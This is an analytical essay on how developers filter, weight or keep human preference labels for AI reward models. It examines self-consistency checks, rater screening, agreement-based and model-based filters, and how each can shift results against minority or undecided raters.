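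Horter and colleagues recognise that letting an AI model overrule what people say they want risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for the Linda problem, where the experimenters could rely on probability theory. It doesn't work for the promise example, because an experiment can show that the number of strangers barely affects people's choices, but not how much it should affect them.

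## Inconsistency with oneself

An AI judge that looks for biased choices needs some idea of what an unbiased choice would be. A developer without that standard can instead compare the scores each rater gives the same answer at different times. If a rater gives an answer 90 points on Monday and 20 on Thursday, at least one of those scores doesn't reflect a settled view, regardless of what the answer deserves.

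Developers can check this in several ways:

- In a test–retest check, the rater sees the same item again, after long enough to have forgotten her first response.
- In a rewording check, she sees the same request in different words.
- In a reversal check, she sees the same two answers with their sides swapped.

The reversal check can separate two kinds of bad rater. Someone who clicks at random contradicts herself on about half of the reversed pairs, while someone who always clicks left contradicts herself on all of them.

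Gavin Abercrombie, Verena Rieser and Dirk Hovy argued in 2023 that researchers who collect labels for text should measure self-agreement as well as agreement between raters. They had reviewed the field and found that few researchers reported self-agreement.

### Why the idea looks neutral

Raters can pass these checks whatever their views, as long as they judge consistently. A lone dissenter does as well as someone who always sides with the majority, because the developer never compares the two. Fleisig and colleagues describe a need for such checks among researchers who treat disagreement as information, since they still have to keep out spam without discarding the disagreement. One candidate they mention is how well a rater's labels on similar items correlate.

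Self-consistency also passes the swap test, provided the developer reverses both of the rater's choices. A rater who picked A twice would then have picked B twice, so her choices would still match.

The checks assume that the rater's values did not change between the two occasions and that the two items are the same in every way that matters to her. The second assumption is safe for an exact repeat, but somebody has to judge whether it holds for a rewording.

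### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues recount that in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political survey questions barely correlated with their own answers at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Even well-informed people give them on questions they have never thought about.

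In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, which is that people often construct a preference while they are answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher score. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. A constructed preference contains some information, since the considerations are real, but a different question might have brought others to mind.

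Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should exclude or down-weight non-attitudes. For constructed preferences, they think developers should improve the question and interpret the answers with caution. They accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably train on.

### Repeated answers in PRISM

To find out how common these problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two public datasets. One was PRISM. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants scored each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

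Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a rater. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%).

The user's message was identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but only 65 also had identical model answers. In the rest, the rater may have given a different score because she was reading a different answer.

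An appendix gives a much higher rate, 54.9%, for a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. This is close to the 56.4% the paper reports for the median rater, so both figures probably come from the same kind of pair. Over 26,000 pairs in the pool have identical messages. But only about 500 of the 27,172 messages in PRISM repeat another one, so most of these pairs are almost certainly rival answers to a single message, and participants were supposed to score such answers differently.

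The best evidence is a set of 44 pairs in which the message, the answer and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
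| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

By design, the set contains only pairs whose scores differ by at least 15 points, so it can't show how often raters scored an exact repeat the same way.

The way PRISM collected its scores may also explain some of the 44. In the first turn of a conversation, participants saw answers from up to four models at once. An answer that looks excellent beside three refusals may look ordinary beside three better answers, so a rater could give the same answer 87 in one conversation and 54 in another without changing her mind. This difference would not matter to a developer who only used the scores to rank the answers within each turn.

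In later turns, participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues scored two answers that the same model generated with some randomness. For a simple greeting, the two answers could easily be identical and appear side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 pairs as separate occasions, but their selection steps don't include a check that the answers came from different turns. Scoring two identical greetings 50 and 100 on the same screen is odd, but it isn't evidence that a participant's opinion changed over time. Kirk and colleagues warn that this kind of scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

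### Deciding what people could care about

Ghafouri and colleagues could not categorize a pair from its scores alone, so they also judged its content, including whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They classified all 18 pairs of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual pairs, but none of the 18 pairs about matters of opinion, values or creative tasks.

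The researchers present this pattern as support for their categories, although they had classified the pairs partly by content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

A developer who followed this scheme would discard inconsistent scores for greetings but keep equally inconsistent scores for political answers. This assumes that nobody minds how a model says hello, but some people find a cheerful greeting irritating and others find a plain one cold. A rater who is undecided between the two has as much of a preference as one who is undecided about Kanye West. Deciding which inconsistent scores to discard therefore presupposes some values, even though the self-consistency check itself is neutral.

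Whether a rating falls into the category of measurement artifacts depends on the score itself. One rater gave 91 points to a reply that only repeated the user's message, and Ghafouri and colleagues took this as a sign of confusion. Few people would disagree, but that is because they share the view that such a reply is useless.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains no exact repeats, because each of its 100 participants rated each of its 150 prompts only once. They rated how harmful it would be for an AI model to answer the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, graded from harmless to clearly harmful. The final set could include up to two versions of the same request, so two similar prompts may differ in harm on purpose.

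Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, or 35.7%. One of the researchers then examined the pairs and judged that only three asked for the same thing, while the other four differed in a way that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater had scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which was counted as correct in the later analysis.

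The three equivalent pairs are therefore the real test:

| What both prompts ask about | Average scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| All three | | 16.7% |

One rater gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the average scores for that pair are also 15 points apart, so the raters as a group thought the version about ignoring alarms was worse than the one about maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. They may have reacted to frightening words, or the second version may have sounded more like an engineering problem.

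The pair about the app is better evidence of unsettled judgement. The average scores are almost the same, yet over a fifth of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, some up and some down. A shared reaction to the wording would not produce this. In a follow-up survey of 15 participants, about 13% gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

Deciding that two wordings are equivalent can involve values. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. The second group was less likely to say yes, perhaps because they thought about the consequences for the wearer and wanted to be surer before finding someone at fault. A rewording check would record this difference as a contradiction.

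One of the example rewordings that Ghafouri and colleagues consider valid replaces a question about how harmful a prompt is with one about how dangerous it is. A rater who thinks a cruel joke about a classmate is harmful but not dangerous would fail that check because she paid attention to the words.

### Whether steadier raters are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters tend to see less harm, because the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored harm 13.2 points higher than the rest. According to their abstract, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If so, a filter that doesn't take raters' opinions into account would still make a model considerably more cautious.

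However, this result doesn't come from repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same rater's scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

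They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. The trouble is that the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose three raters score five prompts from the same theme, in order from mildest to most serious, and random sets of five from each rater's scores have an average variance of 1,000:

| Rater | Scores | Variance | Ratio |
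|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the whole theme as off limits | 90, 95, 95, 95, 100 | 12.5 | 0.0125 |
| Separates mild prompts from serious ones | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Answers at random | 70, 10, 90, 30, 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The second rater puts the prompts in exactly the intended order, but she has the same ratio as someone who isn't paying attention. The strict rater's ratio is 80 times lower, so she looks far more consistent. Keeping only raters with low ratios would favor people who condemn a whole subject over people who draw distinctions within it.

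The scale's upper limit adds to this effect. The variance of scores can reach 2,500 when they average 50, but only 475 when they average 95. Dividing by the rater's usual variation corrects for this if she gives high scores to everything, but not if she gives high scores to one theme and mixed scores to the rest. Part of the strong correlation between the ratio and strictness (−0.65) may therefore come from the formula.

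Careless answers could also make inconsistent raters look permissive. Random scores average about 50, so if careful raters give a serious prompt 80, someone who answers at random 30% of the time will average 71 without being more tolerant of harm. On a mild prompt that careful raters score at 20, the same person will average 29 and look stricter than they do. The overall effect depends on how serious the prompts are, and the 14 prompts in the seven similar pairs averaged only about 55. If the rest are similar, random answers would hardly change a rater's average. Careful raters would have to average over 63 for even someone who answered every prompt at random to fall 13.2 points short. Li and colleagues had also excluded eight people who failed attention checks. Carelessness therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap, leaving the formula and real differences of opinion to explain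 the rest. A developer could separate carelessness from permissive views by comparing the two halves on mild prompts alone, where carelessness would make the inconsistent half look stricter.

The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two comparisons, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. According to the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and recorded whether the majority scored each prompt above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which nearly matches the reported figure.

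Li and colleagues chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of the range of harm, where a small change in the panel can change the majority judgment. Randomly splitting the raters into two halves would also change it for some of these prompts, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

### Who gets removed

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from 14 rater traits, including age, race, education, politics and measures of personality and moral outlook, but none had a clear effect. About half of the variation in the ratio came from differences between themes, and only about a tenth came from stable differences between raters.

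On this evidence, a filter based on the ratio would not obviously disproportionately remove one demographic group. It would still remove permissive raters more often than strict ones, and that imbalance determines how the result shifts. If raters are inconsistent mainly on certain subjects, removing people is a clumsy remedy because it also discards their labels on other subjects.

There is also evidence that the PluriHarms scores express something personal and fairly stable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores on 100 prompts and asked it to predict her scores on the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given all the raters' average scores instead. If her answers were random, her own scores would have been no more useful than the group's. Some of the improvement may come simply from learning which part of the scale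 she tends to use.

Nobody has yet shown that filtering by self-consistency produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues say this is an open question.

### Steady prejudice, changed minds and divided loyalties

Even a perfect measure of self-consistency would let some bad labels through. A rater who marks down every answer written in a regional dialect, or who always picks the longer answer, is completely consistent. A rater who copies a chatbot's recommendations will usually be consistent too, because the chatbot tends to recommend the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues add the case of a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive.

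The opposite mistake is to reject a rater who changed her mind for a good reason, as the one who lost patience with evasive answers may have done. A developer can look for such changes by checking whether raters mostly switch in the same direction. If 20 raters switch from A to B and 20 switch from B to A, the changes are probably noise. If 35 switch to B and 5 to A, something happened between the two occasions, and the developer should find out what before rejecting anyone.

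People who are torn between two values are harder to protect. If a rater picks one answer with probability p each time she sees a pair, her chance of making the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each rater. Suppose a developer repeats 20 comparisons and keeps raters who match themselves on at least 14:

| Rater | Chance of the same choice twice | Chance of passing |
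|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 6% |
| Torn, and picks her slight favorite 65% of the time | 55% | 12% |
| Has clear preferences, and picks her favorite 90% of the time | 82% | 95% |

The check catches most random clickers, but it removes nearly as many of the torn raters. Suppose 20 of 100 raters care only about accuracy and always choose A, the more accurate answer. The other 80 care about both accuracy and warmth, and choose B, the warmer answer, 65% of the time. B wins with 52% of the labels. If the 80 are equally torn on the repeated items, the filter keeps all of the first group and about ten of the second, and A then wins with 79%. The filter reverses the result because the raters who care only about accuracy find the choice easy and so answer consistently.

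Keeping the raters who were torn would have done less damage, even if some random clickers stayed too. Collecting more labels can make up for random clicks, but not for a filter that keeps removing people who see both sides.

A developer can also let raters say that they have no opinion, so that each rater decides for herself whether she has a view on something as minor as a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this and note that survey results change considerably when people can answer "I don't know". This option works best alongside a separate button for a tie, so that a rater who cares about both answers equally doesn't have to say she has no opinion.

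## Disagreement with researchers, other raters or a model

Developers who can't tell whether a label is right often ask whether a researcher, another rater or an AI model would have given the same one. A filter that removes labels for disagreeing with any of these fails the swap test, because it would have kept the dissenting rater's label if she had chosen the other answer. The filter's assumptions about values depend on whose judgement it treats as correct.

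### Agreement with researchers

OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT partly by how well they matched its own researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, lists four criteria:

- how often the candidate and the researchers agreed about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings
- how closely the candidate's rankings of several answers matched the researchers' rankings
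- how well, in the researchers' opinion, the candidate wrote answers to sensitive requests
- which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech about

OpenAI used soft cut-offs of 75% on the first two and 6 out of 7 on the third. It ended up with about 40 raters.

A test like this can select strongly for values. Suppose a company gives candidates 50 comparisons and hires those who match its researchers on at least 75%. Half of the candidates balance caution against helpfulness as the researchers do, and match them 80% of the time. The other half are just as careful but strike a different balance, and match them 65% of the time. About 81% of the first group pass, compared with 7% of the second, so 92% of the raters hired share the researchers' view, up from half of the candidates.

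OpenAI acknowledged in its paper that the model had learned the researchers' own preferences, among others, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases. They also changed the instructions, so that raters put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who always put harmlessness first would have looked good only in the final evaluations.

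OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with each other slightly more (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6%). The screening doesn't seem to have made the raters more consistent or changed the main result. But GPT-3 was so much worse at following instructions that people with very different values could agree on which answers were better. The comparison doesn't show how the two groups would have differed on sensitive requests, which were the reason for the screening.

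In the same year, Anthropic screened raters without an agreement test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its researchers guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations with a model are also good judges of its answers. They spot-checked the raters' writing and let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. This screen passes the swap test because it ignores which answers a rater prefers, but it could still favor educated people and native speakers. It also concentrated influence, because the researchers assessed only the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had supplied roughly 80% of the data by then.

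When the researchers later labeled some comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model trained on the raters' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This can happen because a reward model averages over many labels, so random errors partly cancel out. If Anthropic had dropped raters for agreeing with its researchers too rarely, it would have thrown away labels that were more useful in aggregate than the 63% agreement rate suggests.

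Some recent projects screen raters by expert taste. *HPSv3* (2025), a paper on preferences between AI-generated images, accepted only raters who matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The artists had reached 80% agreement on the test set. If that means a typical artist matched the consensus 80% of the time, over a third of the artists would have failed the test. A careful rater whose taste matched theirs on 60% of pairs would have had a 5% chance of passing.

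Qualifications are a less value-laden way to find experts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, work experience in software to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. These requirements don't specify which opinions raters should hold, though people with the same degree may share some.

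### Agreement with other raters

Wang and colleagues filtered labels by agreement after collecting them. Three to five raters scored each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other. If even those differed by more than two points, they dropped the comparison because they considered it too subjective or thought a rater had missed something important. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the filtered labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement.

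The researchers attribute some of this to the filter itself, which can produce agreement where there was none. Suppose 60% of raters think A is two points better than neutral and 40% think B is two points better than neutral. Two raters picked at random would then agree 52% of the time.

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons kept | Agreement among the scores kept | A's share of the comparisons kept |
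|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 28% | 100% | 77% |
| Five | 100% | 100% | 68% |

With three raters, the filter keeps only unanimous comparisons. With five, at least three always agree, so the filter keeps three matching votes and discards the dissenting ones. Either way, the raters seem to agree perfectly, and A's measured share is higher than its true 60%.

*HPSv3* is stricter. It had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of images and used only pairs with over 95% confidence between raters for training. If confidence means the share of raters who chose the winner, the raters had to be unanimous on every pair, since 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. A preference held by a fifth of the raters would almost never make it into the training data.

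Agreement can also come from training raters to answer alike. In NVIDIA's data, raters from Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, tended to score near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its raters to give stronger judgements, though the questions also differed. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wrote precise rules for classifying violence on television. Their coders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

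Whether raters disagree about an item depends partly on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data in two tasks, first choosing the better answer and then scoring each answer separately. In the choice task, dropping the 13% of comparisons with the largest disagreements raised agreement (kappa) from 0.43 to 0.72. However, the two tasks had only about 25% of their contested items in common, compared with about 11% expected by chance, even though the same two people labeled each item both times. A developer who changed the question format would therefore remove a mostly different set of items.

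Raters sometimes see the same strengths and weaknesses in two answers but disagree about how to trade one quality for another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Deleting comparisons where raters disagree over such a trade-off would remove evidence about it. Asking about each quality separately avoids that loss, but it leaves the developer to set the balance during training.

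### Estimating who is right without an answer key

Majority voting gives every rater the same say. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, even if nobody knows the right answers:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often she matches those guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters with higher scores.
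4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

The full model estimates a separate error rate for each true label. In a simpler version for two-way choices, each rater has a single accuracy, a, and her vote has the weight

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who is right half the time gets 0.

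This works well when items have right answers. Suppose three people count how often a name appears in a document. One is right 95% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote would be right 82% of the time. With the weights above, the best rater outvotes the other two together, so the result is right 95% of the time. A majority vote helps even if no rater stands out, since five raters who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 94% of the time. The case for relying on agreement weakens as tasks move along Kraus and Kroll's scale from observable facts to personal judgement. Even on factual tasks, agreement can't reveal mistakes that raters share, such as those caused by a strain they are all under.

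The method also assumes that every item has one true label for everybody. Suppose 80% of raters hold one set of values and 20% hold another. They prefer the same answer on 60% of comparisons and opposite answers on the other 40%. With enough raters per item, the first guess nearly always matches the majority's preference. The method then scores four kinds of rater like this:

| Rater | Matches the guessed labels | Weight | MACE competence |
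|---|---|---|---|
| Majority values, slips on 5% of items | 95% | 2.9 | 90% |
| Majority values, also guesses on 40% of items | 77% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Minority values, slips on 5% of items | 59% | 0.4 | 18% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The careful minority rater gets a third of the weight of someone who doesn't read 40% of the items. Her vote then counts for less in the next round, so the guesses on contested items favour the majority even more strongly. If the two groups disagreed on 60% of items, she would match only 41% of the guesses and her weight would be negative, so her vote for B would count as evidence for A.

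The last column comes from a newer method called MACE (2013). It assumes that a rater either gives the true label or spams, which means answering from habit without regard to the item. Her competence, c, is the share of items on which she gives the true label. If her spam is evenly split between two answers, then

share of matches = c + (1 − c) / 2

The minority rater's 59% gives a competence of 18%, as if she had spammed on 82% of the items, although she gave her honest view on nearly all of them.

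### A separate truth for each group

*NUTMEG* works like MACE but infers a separate true label for each group of raters. A careful member of the minority therefore matches her own group's label 95% of the time and gets a competence of 90%. Someone who clicks at random matches either group's labels only by chance and still gets a competence of zero.

*NUTMEG*'s developers tested it on 150 simulated raters, split 80 to 20 between two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. Across simulations with varying amounts of spam and disagreement, its estimates of the raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE's correlation was not significantly lower for the minority than for the majority. But correlation measures whether a method ranks raters in the right order, so it wouldn't show whether MACE had scored everyone in a group too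 low by the same amount. The simulation also favored *NUTMEG* because it matched the method's assumption that raters give their group's true label unless they are spamming.

On real data, cleaning the labels with it improved predictions of how different groups rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The developers looked at the examples and concluded that people disagreed about offensiveness as individuals, not as groups. For instance, some minded vulgar language in an encouraging remark and others didn't.

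The smaller a minority is among raters, the more labels per item it takes to recover its views. Five labels per item were enough to do so with 92% accuracy when 30% of the simulated raters belonged to the minority, but even 15 were too few when only 10% did.

*NUTMEG* also protects only the groups that a developer gives it, so the choice of groups determines which disagreements it treats as real views instead of spam. If the developer divides raters by age but they disagree along religious lines, a religious minority will be outvoted in every age group and look incompetent. Even if the groups are right, a rater who disagrees with most of their own group will look incompetent too.

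In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group raters who tend to agree with each other, which avoids asking for demographic details. In tests on 40 datasets in 18 languages, training on these groups predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling every rater separately. But they set the number of groups by the smallest number of raters on any item and preferred an odd number to avoid ties, and neither rule has much to do with how many viewpoints exist. Raters who all copy the same chatbot also agree with each other, so this method could wrongly treat them as a group with its own perspective.

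### Agreement with a model

Model-based filters remove labels that a model would not have predicted. Their results vary a great deal. *Clean First, Align Later* tested 13 cleaning methods, including a committee of six public reward models that vote on whether each label is wrong. A language model trained on the remaining labels then wrote answers, and another reward model scored them:

| Labels removed | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
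|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Those an AI judge disagrees with | 6.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Those a reward model trained on the same data fits worst | 6.3 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Those most of the committee disagrees with | 7.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Those the whole committee disagrees with | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

The committee's majority vote did best on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that the whole committee rejected almost halved the score, but the majority vote, which removes those labels and more, raised it well above the starting point. Label quality can't easily explain that, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs. The scores also came from a reward model, which may favor a filter made of reward models.

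The third row of the table has a further problem, because the filter learned from the labels it judges. Suppose 60 of 100 careful raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, and a developer repeatedly removes the 20% of labels that the reward model fits worst:

| | Labels for A | Labels for B | A's share | A's fitted lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| After one round | 60 | 20 | 75% | 1.10 |
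| After two rounds | 60 | 4 | 94% | 2.71 |

The reward model learns that most raters prefer A, so every vote for B looks like an error. Filtering raises the model's accuracy on the remaining labels from 60% to 94%, although the raters made no mistakes. The method in the benchmark runs only one round, but that turns a modest majority into a large one. Testing each label with a model trained on the other labels doesn't solve this, because most of the other 99 raters still prefer A.

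An automatic error detector can flag far more labels than a developer could plausibly call mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool that uses a model's predictions to find suspect labels, to several preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset from online forums. A model that guessed at random would disagree with half of all labels that choose between two responses, so the SHP figure may reflect a weak detector as much as bad labels. For HH-RLHF, even the reward model that Sharma and colleagues used as a comparison predicted only about 71% of raters' choices, so much of the apparent error in that dataset may be ordinary disagreement.

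Filtering with a model trained on other data breaks the loop but brings in someone else's judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) began with preference labels that people had verified, then filtered tens of millions more pairs without human help. It kept labels that its best reward model already agreed with. It used language models to relabel other pairs, and trained a separate "gold" reward model on all the verified examples to stand in for true human preferences. The people who verified those examples therefore influenced millions of labels they never saw.

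An AI judge can also remove evidence that two answers are equally good. For *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, the developers used GPT-4o as the comparison and discarded pairs with low-confidence or ambiguous preferences, where ambiguous ones included those of "equal quality".

Agreement among several AI judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did, which they think may indicate bias and a lack of diversity. Models that share a habit, such as favoring longer answers, will outvote a rater who doesn't share it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) identifies the internal features behind AI judges' position and length bias and switches those features off. It also treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target, since those labels have their own biases.

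*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural minorities, keeps the kind of labels that other projects treat as errors. It compares a minority's labels with the predictions of a general reward model, discards the ones that match and keeps the ones that don't, because those show what is distinctive about the group.

The reversed filter also increases the share of real mistakes. Suppose a minority labels 1,000 items, shares the general preference on 800 of them, differs on the other 200, and makes mistakes on 10% of each group. The filter keeps 180 labels that express the minority's distinctive preference and 80 mistakes on items where it shares the general preference, so mistakes rise from 10% of the labels to 31%.

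### Training on the disagreement

Contested items can be worth keeping even when a task has a clear goal. For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of clips of a simulated walking figure and asked which was the better example of standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models on 100 pairs chosen in different ways, then used those models to train the figure. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained on the task's built-in reward.

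| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreed-upon | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreed-upon | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within the normal variation. The pairs with the least agreement did worst for all three movements. The test covered only one round of feedback on simple movements, and 27 pairs were in both the highest and the lowest group. Still, the results don't support training only on clear cases. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that weak preferences and ties were useful at this stage. A reward model trained only on obvious winners has little chance to learn when two options are nearly equal.

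The Bradley–Terry model can use the split between raters without a filter. A split of 60 to 40 puts A's score 0.41 above B's, and a split of 95 to 5 puts it 2.94 above. A majority vote turns both into "A is better" and loses the difference. ResponseRank also uses agreement between raters, and did best when it treated agreement as a sign of a strong preference. This requires several labels on the same or similar items, but OpenAI had only one label for most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

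A pooled model still can't distinguish a slight preference for A that everyone shares from a strong disagreement between two groups. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) trains one network with a separate output for each rater. The outputs share most of the network, so it learns from all the raters' labels together while keeping their views separate. On seven tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions, this predicted the majority's label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. The spread between the outputs also predicted disagreement about a post more accurately than standard measures of uncertainty did.

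It can work better partly because majority labels are often inconsistent. If most of one panel finds a phrase offensive and most of another doesn't, two posts containing the same phrase get opposite labels. A model that is given the identity of each rater can learn that the panels differed.

The method doesn't filter out careless raters, since someone who clicks at random gets an output too. Fleisig and colleagues describe one way to add quality control, which is to test raters on items so clear-cut that no reasonable person could disagree, then keep their dissent on everything else. Separate outputs are also practical only for small workforces. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had 18 raters in one dataset and 82 in the other, while over 6,400 people worked on NVIDIA's dataset.

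The finished model has to give one answer, so someone must decide how to combine the raters' views. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses their method. In AfriHate, one of the datasets that Belay and colleagues used, four raters sometimes split evenly over whether a post was hate speech, and the dataset's creators labeled those posts "hate".

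## How to use and check a filter when the true values are unknown

A developer with a suspect label can delete it, give it less weight, send it back to the rater, or keep it and report how much it might matter. The best choice depends on what the rater would have said under better conditions, which is unknown. The developer can still plan the work so that fewer labels look suspect, set the filter's rules before seeing their effects, and measure how much the result depends on the filter.

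### Before collection

Showing items in random order takes almost no effort and makes later filtering safer. If every rater gets the medical questions last and the developer drops late labels, most of the medical labels are lost. If the order is random, dropping the last hour of labels removes about the same share of every kind of question. Bing's researchers also advise collecting labels for competing models during the same hours.

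The evidence for session caps and breaks is weak. No published experiments seem to test whether either improves preference labels, and the Swedish nurses made much the same decisions before and after a break. A developer could easily test breaks by giving one to a random half of the raters after the first hour, then comparing the two groups' labels from the second hour. There is a separate reason to cap each person's total. Crowdsourcing projects often set no limit, so a dataset may reflect only the opinions of its most prolific raters, as Fleisig and colleagues point out.

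A "no preference" button can also help developers find ambiguous items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest tracking how often raters use an option like this, but they haven't tested whether it improves the trained model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a reason to want such a button. Ten people compared the same answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. (Some of the others may only have moved to "about the same", which the scale allowed.)

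The no-preference button helps only if the developer uses the ties. Many training methods discard them, including the one by Kaufmann and colleagues. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 have no preference. Counting each tie as half a vote for both answers gives A 60%. Discarding the ties gives A 67%, because it removes everyone who thought the answers were equally good.

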